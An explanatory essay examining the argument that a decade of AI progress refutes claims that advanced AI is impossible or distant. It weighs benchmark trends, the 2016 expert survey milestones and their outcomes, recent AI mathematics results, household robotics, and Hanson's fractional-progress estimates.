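# Extrapolating a decade of AI progress: an argument against claims that advanced AI is impossible or distant

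## The argument and the claims it answers

Advanced AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI, is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. People disagree about when it will arrive, and some deny that it is possible. People often reply to claims that it is impossible or distant by comparing what AI could do ten years ago with what it can do now, and assuming that progress will continue.

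That last step is an extrapolation, an estimate of values outside the observed range that assumes the pattern within it will continue. Drivers extrapolate when they cover 90 kilometres in an hour and expect to cover another 90 in the next. Extrapolation has become a research method in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how Epoch AI and METR, two organisations that study AI progress, track training computation, test performance and algorithmic efficiency and extrapolate the trends.

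Laid out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A decade ago AI systems could do little of what they do now.
2. Researchers can measure the change.
3. The causes of the change will last.
4. If the change continues, it leads to advanced AI.
5. So advanced AI is neither impossible nor distant.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. The comparison with the past is the easiest to accept, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, notes that few people would deny the speed of recent progress. Measurement is more open to doubt. It relies mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to international law. Researchers can plot benchmark scores over time to show a trend. But benchmarks suit tasks with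 a clear definition and an easily checked answer, as BlueDot Impact points out, while an ordinary job involves conflicting feedback and problems with several acceptable solutions. The 2026 review also calls the relation between test scores and general intelligence unclear. It warns that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

### The argument in use

In *At the threshold*, a 2025 chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre begins with the "dramatic advances" of the past ten years and describes the path from present systems to advanced AI as "shockingly short and predictable". Aguirre also supports this claim with a list of fifteen human capabilities that AI systems then lacked or had only in part, and gives odds on whether more computation, known techniques or new research would supply each one. Aguirre concedes that some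 might need new ideas, but writes that, given the money and talent at work, "We should not bet on failure."

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. "If the exponential continues", he wrote, it "cannot possibly" take more than a few years for AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything". (An exponential is a quantity that multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time.) He added that continuation "is not certain" but has "a decade-long track record" behind it.

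The hedge covers only whether progress continues. The sentence says what would follow with a "cannot possibly", and that step needs its own justification, because an exponential describes growth in a particular quantity, and the sentence doesn't specify which. In the surrounding paragraphs, Amodei cites scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computation and training tasks, at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". He also notes that AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, and was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems by the time of the essay. Later progress in mathematics supports his argument. In October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important problems, many of them decades old, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a long essay from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. But this progress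 doesn't establish how far the skills that researchers can measure fall short of "everything".

Other well-known statements give the conclusion without the premises. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2026, "We're only a few years out now". 80,000 Hours quotes both but bases its own case on the trends and their causes. It recommends Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as perhaps the most compelling argument for fast progress.

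### A shift in expectations, or a date

People who use the argument may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that, given recent progress, anyone who thought advanced AI impossible or distant in 2016 should be less sure of that now. The strong claim is that extending a trend line on a chart can tell us when advanced AI will arrive.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argued for the weak version in 2024. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote that AI systems show "a very clear trend of increasing abilities" over decades of research, and that before ChatGPT most researchers, including Bengio, had not expected its abilities for decades. Bengio did not use this trend to predict a date. Advances might continue at the same rate, or they might stall and leave advanced AI decades away, so Bengio thought it sensible to plan for both.

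Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the weak version works. Suppose that someone in 2016 put the odds of advanced AI by 2040 at one to four, a 20% chance, and that the progress of the next ten years was three times as likely if advanced AI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. Multiplying the odds by three gives three to four, or about 43%. The size of the change depends on that factor of three. A sceptic who always expected fluent text and strong mathematics, but has doubts for other reasons, such as whether AI can learn on the job, may put the factor close to one and barely change their estimate. This is reasonable provided they expected those results before seeing them.

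*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the strong version of the argument. It starts from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and projects that AI will be roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. A 5000-fold increase is a little over twelve doublings, which would take about seven years at that rate. The trend measures the difficulty of tasks that a system completes 80% of the time by how long they take humans, so the projection is that AI will complete tasks 5000 times as long, which is a narrower claim than being 5000 times more capable. The paper adds that whether the trend holds for real-world tasks "remains to be seen".

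Small choices in the extrapolation change the projected date. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models in September 2026 could complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and the length of task they could manage had doubled every four months since 2024. A working month is about 167 hours, just under six doublings away, so at that pace models would manage month-long tasks in the second half of 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would do so in early 2030. The shape of the curve is also disputed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the point of slowdown had already passed. Nor does the chart show what task length would count as advanced AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that a model able to do year-long coding tasks "wouldn't quite be AGI, but it would be close", but this is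 a judgement about work in general rather than a reading from the chart.

| Premise | What the weak version needs | What the strong version needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do little of this a decade ago | A large and real gain in ability | The same |
| Researchers can measure the change | Enough to show direction and rough size | A scale that keeps its meaning from end to end, and a known curve |
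| The causes will last | No good reason to expect an early halt | Growth at the assumed rate until the forecast date |
| Continued change leads to advanced AI | The new abilities are among those advanced AI requires | A point on the scale where advanced AI begins |

### A month of growth, projected to adulthood

Baby growth shows how extrapolation can go wrong. The webcomic xkcd worked out what would happen if children kept growing at their first-month rate of about 4.4 centimetres a month. A newborn half a metre long would reach 1.69 metres, an average adult height in the United States, at two years and three months, and would be between 10 and 12 metres tall by age 20. Extrapolating exponentially gives an even larger error. Most healthy full-term babies double their birth weight by four months, according to AboutKidsHealth's *Growth in the first year*. If their weight kept doubling every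 four months, a baby born at 3.5 kilograms would weigh 28 kilograms at age one and more than 100 tonnes at age five. Babies have in fact only tripled their birth weight by age one, and their growth then slows further.

All this counts more against the strong version than the weak one. A month of growth does justify the belief that the child will be bigger next year. But extending that growth in a straight line predicts a height of 1.69 metres at age two, which many children reach only in their teens, and three metres shortly before the fifth birthday, which no child ever reaches. The first month's data alone isn't enough to tell which height will come later than predicted and which will never come.

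The comparison is unfair to AI forecasters because it extrapolates twenty years from one month of data, whereas they usually have several years of data and extend the trend by one to five years. But the mistake about the baby is easier to catch, since anyone can check a growth chart, which records how other children grew. Forecasting from the record of similar cases, rather than from the details of the case at hand, is called taking an outside view. AI has no equivalent of a growth chart, so extending its own trend is an outside view based on only one case, which is still unfinished.

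A forecaster who wants more cases has to decide which ones are similar. Waves of optimism about AI in the 1960s and 1980s ended in "AI winters" when the promised abilities failed to appear, and anyone who thinks the present boom is similar will expect another disappointment. Aguirre is aware of these precedents but thinks the present boom is different, because current systems already outperform people in many domains and have vast computing resources and commercial success behind them. Taking the outside view cannot settle this disagreement, because the forecast depends on which past cases are considered similar.

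### "Never" and "not for decades"

The argument is against two kinds of claim about advanced AI. An impossibility claim is that no machine, or no machine of a given kind, can ever do a stated thing. A distance claim is that advanced AI is possible but many decades away or further.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because no one can perfectly model the complex system of human brain and mind. The rate of progress can't refute a claim that progress has a limit. In the odds calculation, a valid proof of impossibility sets the starting odds at zero, and multiplying them by three leaves them at zero. A critic has to find a flaw in the proof or point to a machine that already does what the proof rules out. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to the book, takes the first approach,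 objecting that Landgrebe and Smith establish only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary.

Some impossibility claims accept the trend. In *Why AGI is impossible*, Bachman argues that AI will handle a growing share of what people do at a computer but never all of it. Midway through a decade of rapid progress, a curve that flattens just short of 100% could look much like one that reaches it. But Bachman's claim rules out only AI that does all of this work, so it could be true even if advanced AI that does nearly all of it is possible.

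Other claims reject one approach to advanced AI without implying that advanced AI is impossible or distant. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no machine trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 undercut that claim within months. Despite his doubts about text, when LeCun was asked in 2025 about the arrival of human-level AI, he answered, "It's several years."

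Claims that advanced AI is distant are about the speed of progress, so evidence of that speed bears on them directly. But a reply doesn't have to prove them false. Bengio, who discusses "impossible" and "only in many decades" under separate headings, answers the second by pointing out that nobody can rule out that some addition to current methods will be enough to build it, and that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place. A government that accepts this has reason to prepare even if it thinks advanced AI is probably decades away.

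The argument also applies to a claim about timing only if that claim puts advanced AI far in the future. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027, which leaves 2028 open. 80,000 Hours reports that many sceptics now expect advanced AI within 20 years. Citing ten years of progress against people like these rebuts a claim they did not make.

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept 2048 as the earliest year for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. He said a robot that understands human beings as a six-year-old does would not come before 2050. He can also cite his record on two nearer predictions, robots that physically help elderly people with a range of tasks and robots that carry a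 parcel inside the front door. He saw no real progress on either in more than eight years.

That is also an extrapolation, but of a flat trend. Brooks and Amodei both project the recent past forward, Brooks from what robots can do in cluttered homes and Amodei from what models can do on a computer. Since advanced AI concerns cognitive work, someone could accept Brooks's dates for household robots and still expect advanced AI within a few years. His prediction about a six-year-old's understanding is harder to set aside, because much expert work depends on understanding other people.

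## What AI could do in 2016 and what it can do in 2026

Brooks and Amodei reach opposite conclusions partly because they look at different tasks. Progress between 2016 and 2026 looks much greater in mathematics than in housework, so the choice of tasks can bias a comparison. A fairer comparison starts from a list of tasks written in 2016, before anyone knew which of them AI would master.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems.

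### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016 the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The team left the subject out of the invitation because people with strong views about the future of AI might have been more likely to reply. It also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and judged the differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin to be small.

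AI Impacts, the project that ran the survey, reports in its post *some survey results* that each respondent received four milestones at random. Each forecast therefore rests on few answers, from 24 for the video game StarCraft to 52 for working out the physical laws of a virtual world. Respondents were asked to count a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, even if no laboratory would choose to.

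Grace and colleagues asked for dates in two ways. Some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. Others gave the chance of it within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so they should agree, but often they don't. Patrick Levermore (2023), who later scored the forecasts, gives the example of a song good enough for the US top forty. Respondents asked for the year with an even chance gave a median answer of ten years away, while those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves over both kinds of question, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

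On that measure, respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. They also answered questions about human-level AI as a whole, including one about recent AI progress, whose answers the team could extrapolate from.

### Ten milestones and their outcomes

The table shows ten of the milestones, with each forecast converted to a calendar year by adding it to 2016 and rounding. Outcomes up to early 2023 come from Levermore and the essayist Scott Alexander (in *Through a Glass Darkly*), who each scored the whole list that year. They agree on all but one of the 32 milestones, the school essay, which Alexander counted as reached in 2023 and Levermore, writing in the same few months, did not.

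| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not reached by early 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Reached in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not reached by early 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft II | 2022 | Not reached by early 2023 |
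| Write Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list | 2024 | Reached in 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical human | 2024 | Reached in 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not reached by early 2023 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Reached in 2023, by Alexander's scoring |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Solved every problem of the December 2025 paper |
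| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Proofs of that standard in 2026, mostly of problems that humans had posed |

In 2023, Alexander judged that the experts had got it "just right". By his count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and AI had missed only one milestone, Angry Birds, by the date they were 90% sure it would be reached. Levermore largely agreed, judging that the experts had expected about nine milestones by then and that AI had reached ten. He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (one for yes, zero for no). Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, and would have done worse if all their predicted waiting times had been multiplied or divided by 1.5.

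The weak version of the argument depends on how surprising the decade was. The people who made these forecasts also did not expect an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans until 2061. If the milestones arrived roughly on schedule, someone who shared the experts' views in 2016 had little reason in 2023 to move that date earlier.

Since then the verdict has become much harder to defend. In 2023 the most distant forecasts could count against the experts only if AI had already beaten them. AI has now reached the Putnam milestone about 24 years earlier than forecast. According to Levermore's figures, the experts gave AI a 10% chance of reaching it by 2031, and it did so more than five years before that. AI has probably beaten the forecast for research mathematics by even more. Anyone who shared the 2016 view of these two milestones has reason to reconsider.

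Alexander's 2023 verdict also depended on which dates he used. He called the school essay forecast "exactly right" because his date for it was 2023, but that date comes from only one of the two ways of asking the question. The average over both, which Grace and colleagues published, was 2026, so by that measure AI was about three years early.

The experts were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach but much less accurate about which ones, since some came earlier than forecast and others later. The six milestones that AI reached early, by Alexander's dates, all involve producing text, code or images. The late ones include StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games and laundry. Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

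### Doubts from the repeated surveys

Alexander trusted the result less after looking at a second survey. Grace's team asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. Respondents expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI called Pluribus had beaten a former winner in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to the judges Alexander consulted, reached five more milestones at once, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

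Alexander's explanation is that many people answer such questions by naming a length of time that sounds suitable, so something hard but not hopeless is always "about ten years away". Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the six years expected if everyone had kept naming the same length of time. If the 2016 experts answered this way, their success was partly luck. Their answers about human-level AI support this suspicion. The date by which they gave it even odds was 45 years away when they were asked about all tasks, and 122 years away when they were asked about all occupations.

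The forecasts for mathematics, however, moved earlier. On Alexander's figures, the date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027 and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. So the researchers had foreseen some of the coming change by 2022, before AI had come near either milestone. In other areas they became more cautious. In late 2023, almost a year after the launch of ChatGPT, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had for 15 of the 18 milestones that could be compared.

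### Images, games, language and software

The milestone descriptions also show what AI could do in 2016, because the survey team added notes on the best systems at the time.

In 2016, the best image recognition programs were deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections in many layers. They often needed hundreds of labelled pictures to learn a new category, whereas a person can usually recognize a platypus after seeing one picture. Survey respondents were asked when AI could watch a short video of a scene and make a realistic video of it from a different angle. The forecast was 2028, but both scorers judged that AI had done it by early 2023. Image generators can now produce photorealistic pictures and video from a written description, a task that was not on the survey's list.

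In 2016, AI looked strongest at games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. But by the survey team's estimate, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. Lee had played about 50,000 in his life, so AlphaGo had needed roughly 2,000 times as much practice. Another DeepMind program outperformed professional game testers on 47% of Atari games, after hundreds of hours of play.

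Several milestones therefore required AI to learn as quickly as people do: to beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as those players had, to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes, or to pick up an unfamiliar computer game in ten. AI had reached none of these by early 2023. In the 2022 survey, researchers put the Go milestone at 2032, more than seven years later than the 2016 forecast that Alexander gives. These milestones may be unmet partly because few people were trying to reach them. A laboratory gains little by training a Go program on 50,000 games when it can use a hundred million. Lack of interest may also explain why AI had not beaten the human champions of Angry Birds.

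Anyone who has used a chatbot can easily see the change in language ability. The 2016 respondents thought AI would take seven years to answer simple factual questions from the internet better than an expert. They expected it to take about ten years to handle open-ended questions, and about ten to handle questions with no settled answer, such as what causes birth and death rates to fall as countries grow richer. Alexander dates all three abilities to 2022. Two more practical language tasks took longer, and in 2023 neither scorer thought AI could yet translate most popular languages as well as a fluent amateur or staff a bank's telephone line as well as a person.

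In 2016, one kind of neural network could not learn to sort lists of numbers longer than those it had been trained on, and the experts thought AI was eight years away from writing a sorting program, which takes a few lines of code. The best models of 2026 can usually complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. They are less reliable at more varied paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its best public model in November 2026.

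### Mathematics

Mathematics has moved furthest from what the experts expected, and most of the movement came within a single year.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. A year later, a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, achieved the first perfect score by an AI (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

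The Putnam competition, for university students, fell between the two. For the December 2025 exam, the start-up Axiom arranged for an official supervisor to send it the problems as each part began. Its program, AxiomProver, solved all twelve, eight of them within the time allowed, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). It wrote its answers in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two other systems have since solved all twelve. *LEAP* (2026), which presents one of them, reports a total running time of 822 minutes for that system, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for the third system, Numina-Lean-Agent. Human entrants get six hours, so the programs equalled the highest possible human score, but not always under the same conditions.

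Unlike competition problems, research problems have no known solutions. In May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that five leading journals had accepted work based on AxiomProver's proofs. Humans had supplied the problems and written the articles. The following month, mathematicians tested several models on ten research problems that the models had not seen before. The best model solved six, and Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, concluded that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, put the number solved at "six or seven".

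That judgement was soon out of date. OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-made solutions on a single day in the autumn, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate.

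According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the day after the announcement and found every step valid. Proof-checkers cannot establish whether the statement proved is the one people care about, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts would have to confirm this themselves. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed the work as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

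Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a result the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog that week. Computer scientists had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers in much the same way as the determinant. It means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

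These results are far harder than the typical theorem in a good journal, so AI has met the difficulty requirement of the survey's milestone for research mathematics. But the milestone also requires AI to work autonomously and to decide what to prove. Humans posed both problems long ago. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge also steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, moving it from a simpler setting to another in which two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. How much of the milestone AI has reached depends on the weight given to choosing the question.

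### Laundry, LEGO and household robots

Three of the 32 milestones need a robot body, and two of those, laundry and LEGO, need something like hands. According to the survey team's note on LEGO, a robot had joined single large pieces by 2016, but the milestone was to build any set from its box of parts and printed instructions, without specialised hardware.

Laundry folding is the clearest case of a forecast date moving later. By Alexander's figures, researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry as well as a person by about the end of 2021, and were 90% sure it would do so within ten years. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027, so the expected wait had shortened by only half a year in six years. Companies have since shown short videos of robots folding clothes, but these are poor evidence that the robots match the speed and quality of an ordinary shop employee, which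 the milestone requires.

The record for household robots in general is no better. Brooks reports a lack of progress on robots that help elderly people or carry parcels indoors, and this is useful evidence because he too wrote his predictions down in advance, in 2018. Both tasks require a robot to handle objects of unpredictable shape in rooms it has not seen before. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but their main task is to avoid touching objects rather than to handle them.

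Robots' progress at folding shirts and AI models' progress at proving theorems differ by decades relative to the same experts' forecasts. This makes it hard to give a single rate for AI progress between 2016 and 2026.

### Choosing examples afterwards

*Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (Richard Ngo, May 2023), the best-known comparison of past and present AI, sets older and newer results side by side in four areas. It does not use a list made in advance. In vision, systems went from generating basic shapes to generating photorealistic images and video. In games, they went from playing Atari to playing strategy games that require long-term planning. The language examples include reasoning and writing code, and the science examples include mathematical proofs and protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Ngo links the progress to computing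 power, noting that modern systems use millions of times more of it than systems did a decade before.

H2O's *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, an online casebook for a university course, introduces the argument from extrapolation by assigning the essay, followed by instructions to "extrapolate these improvements another few years" and consider what AI will be able to do.

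Ngo's method lets a reader compare two pictures and judge the difference without trusting a benchmark or a panel of experts. One good example is also enough to refute a claim that AI could never do a particular task, and a dozen from different areas make it hard to argue that progress was confined to one narrow skill.

But Ngo chose the examples in 2023, when he could see which areas had improved, and an area that hadn't would have been a poor illustration of a revolution. Levermore's scoring, from two months earlier, shows how much this selection can matter. He found that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, or 31%. An essay using only accurate examples could have described a decade of success or one of disappointment, depending on which milestones it included.

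Sceptics can also make the mistake of choosing an example after seeing the result. For instance, they might respond to the example of the Riemann hypothesis by pointing to a robot that cannot fold a shirt.

Side-by-side examples also tend to show a system's best output, so a reader cannot tell whether the system succeeds nine times in ten or once in fifty. They rarely show how much practice or computing the result took, which was the main difference between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Most of the survey's milestones at least include a standard the system has to meet, such as a typical human or the best players.

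A collection of successes leaves out the failures, but a list made in advance can contain only what people thought of at the time. Eight of the 32 milestones concern games, which researchers in 2016 liked to use as tests. None concerns protein folding or generating images from descriptions, two of the advances that most impressed people in the following years. Ngo could include protein folding because he was looking back. A strict score on the 2016 list therefore misses some of the decade's progress.

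Adding the school essay and the Putnam to Levermore's ten gives twelve milestones, or 38% of the list, and a fresh look at speech, translation and songs would probably add more. This percentage doesn't measure progress toward advanced AI, because the list counts winning at poker the same as routinely proving theorems fit for the top journals. Estimating how much progress remains requires deciding how much weight to give each milestone.

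## Estimates of how much of the way has been covered

A forecaster can ask experts in a field to judge what fraction of the way to human-level ability it has covered over some period, then assume that it will cover the rest at the same pace. If the field covered a fraction f in T years, the whole distance takes T/f years, so T/f − T years remain.

If a field covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, the rest would take another 380 years at the same pace. An estimate of 10% leaves 180 years, and 20% leaves 80. When the fraction is small, the result is very sensitive to it. An estimate of 4% leaves 480 years and 6% leaves 313, though hardly anyone could say which of the two describes a field better. Going from 50% to 52% changes the result by only a year and a half.

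### Robin Hanson's survey

In a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson used this method to argue that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Hanson had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and had just gone back to a conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges looked at 2,247 video-sentence pairs. They found the sentence true in 26.7% of the pairs and thought it described an important event in 7.9%. Hanson knew how hard the problem was and found this "actually pretty impressive".

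Hanson guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human level in twenty years, and that progress had not sped up. A few other veterans at a conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the rest would take 180 to 380 years, and he concluded that there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

Over the next five years he asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question, and added their answers to the post. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each answer.

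| Expert and year | Field | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
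| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early vision processing in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | No particular field | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
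| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Some fields were further along. Boi Faltings and Kautz both said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules) had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable over those twenty years, but he gave no fraction.

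Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years before. Otherwise they could define the field afterwards by whatever had gone well. A list of milestones written in advance guards against the same kind of selection. But the rule can also understate progress. Suppose researchers in 1992 saw knowledge representation as the job of writing down facts in a form that a computer could reason with. A program that learned the same facts from text might make that job unnecessary without doing any of it, and an expert who followed the rule strictly could report little progress.

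### Centuries or decades

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also included a version of Hanson's question. Respondents said how long they had worked in their field and what fraction of the distance to human level the field had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the formula to both sets of answers and counted the remaining years from 2020.

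| Whose answers | Number of people | Median years left from 2020 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The 372 years match an answer of 5% given in 2012, which leaves 380 years from then, or 372 from 2020. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. That date is too late if progress in a few fields is enough, and too early if advanced AI also needs a field that does not yet exist.

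Experience accounts for much of the gap between the two surveys. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. When AI Impacts limited the 2016 survey to such people, the median rose from 36 years to 142. But only eight people qualified, so a couple of different answers could have moved the median by decades. It is also still far below 372.

The choice of fields probably explains some of the remaining difference. The 2016 survey covered only machine-learning researchers, two-thirds of whom said that progress in their area was speeding up. Four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who answered that question said the same. Hanson's experts also covered analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as their area. Whether to count such fields depends on whether advanced AI can be built without them.

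*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015), written a year before Grace ran the larger survey, gives further reasons for doubt. The answers Hanson collected in conversation matched his own, so he may have influenced people to agree with him. People may also switch scales between questions. If a field advances by a steady percentage each year, the distance it covers grows each year, but a researcher might report no acceleration because the percentage is not rising.

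Grace also lists the possibility that nobody can estimate such a fraction, which would make the answers meaningless. The 2016 answers give some support to this. Respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, while those who named a narrower area, such as robotics, implied 44 years. But if reaching human level in machine learning as a whole means reaching it in each part, the whole should take at least as long as a typical part.

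When asked directly for a date in the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years, or by 2056. The fractions give the same year. This match is weak confirmation, because the fractions give 2056 only when newcomers and veterans are pooled, and other wordings of the direct question produced other dates.

Hanson trusts veterans' estimates of the fraction of the way covered more than anyone's direct forecast. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people who think about AI in general rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, while someone who has worked on one set of problems for twenty years knows which obstacles nobody has overcome. He also cited the mismatch between people's forecasts for tasks and for jobs. This is a good reason to distrust direct forecasts but a weaker reason to trust the fractions, because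 a list of unsolved problems does not show how long they will take to solve or whether one new technique might solve several at once.

### Why a longer window gives a later date

The formula divides the distance left by the average speed since the expert joined the field. Two colleagues who agree on how far their field has to go can still get different dates because one of them joined earlier.

Imagine a field that covers 1% of the way to human level in its first decade, 2% in its second, 4% in its third and 8% in its fourth. After forty years it has come 15% of the way. Three researchers who know all this and apply the formula correctly get these results:

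| Years in the field | Progress since joining | Distance from the start of their career to human level | Years left by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 100 points | 227 |
| 20 | 12 points | 97 points | 142 |
| 10 | 8 points | 93 points | 106 |

If the pace keeps doubling every decade, the field will reach human level in about 26 years. In that case all three estimates are too long, and the one from the longest career is the furthest off. If the pace instead falls back to its forty-year average, the field will take 227 years, more than twice the newcomer's estimate. Choosing which period to extrapolate from therefore means guessing whether the recent pace will last.

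Respondents with under ten years in their field in 2016 had mostly seen the rise of deep learning, so their short estimates may reflect a real change of pace. AI Impacts also allows that less experienced researchers may overrate the progress they have seen. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalls making that mistake. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, thought that machines must be close to outdoing people at most kinds of thinking, and left for Silicon Valley. He writes that he was "quite wrong" and has seen similar demonstrations in every decade since.

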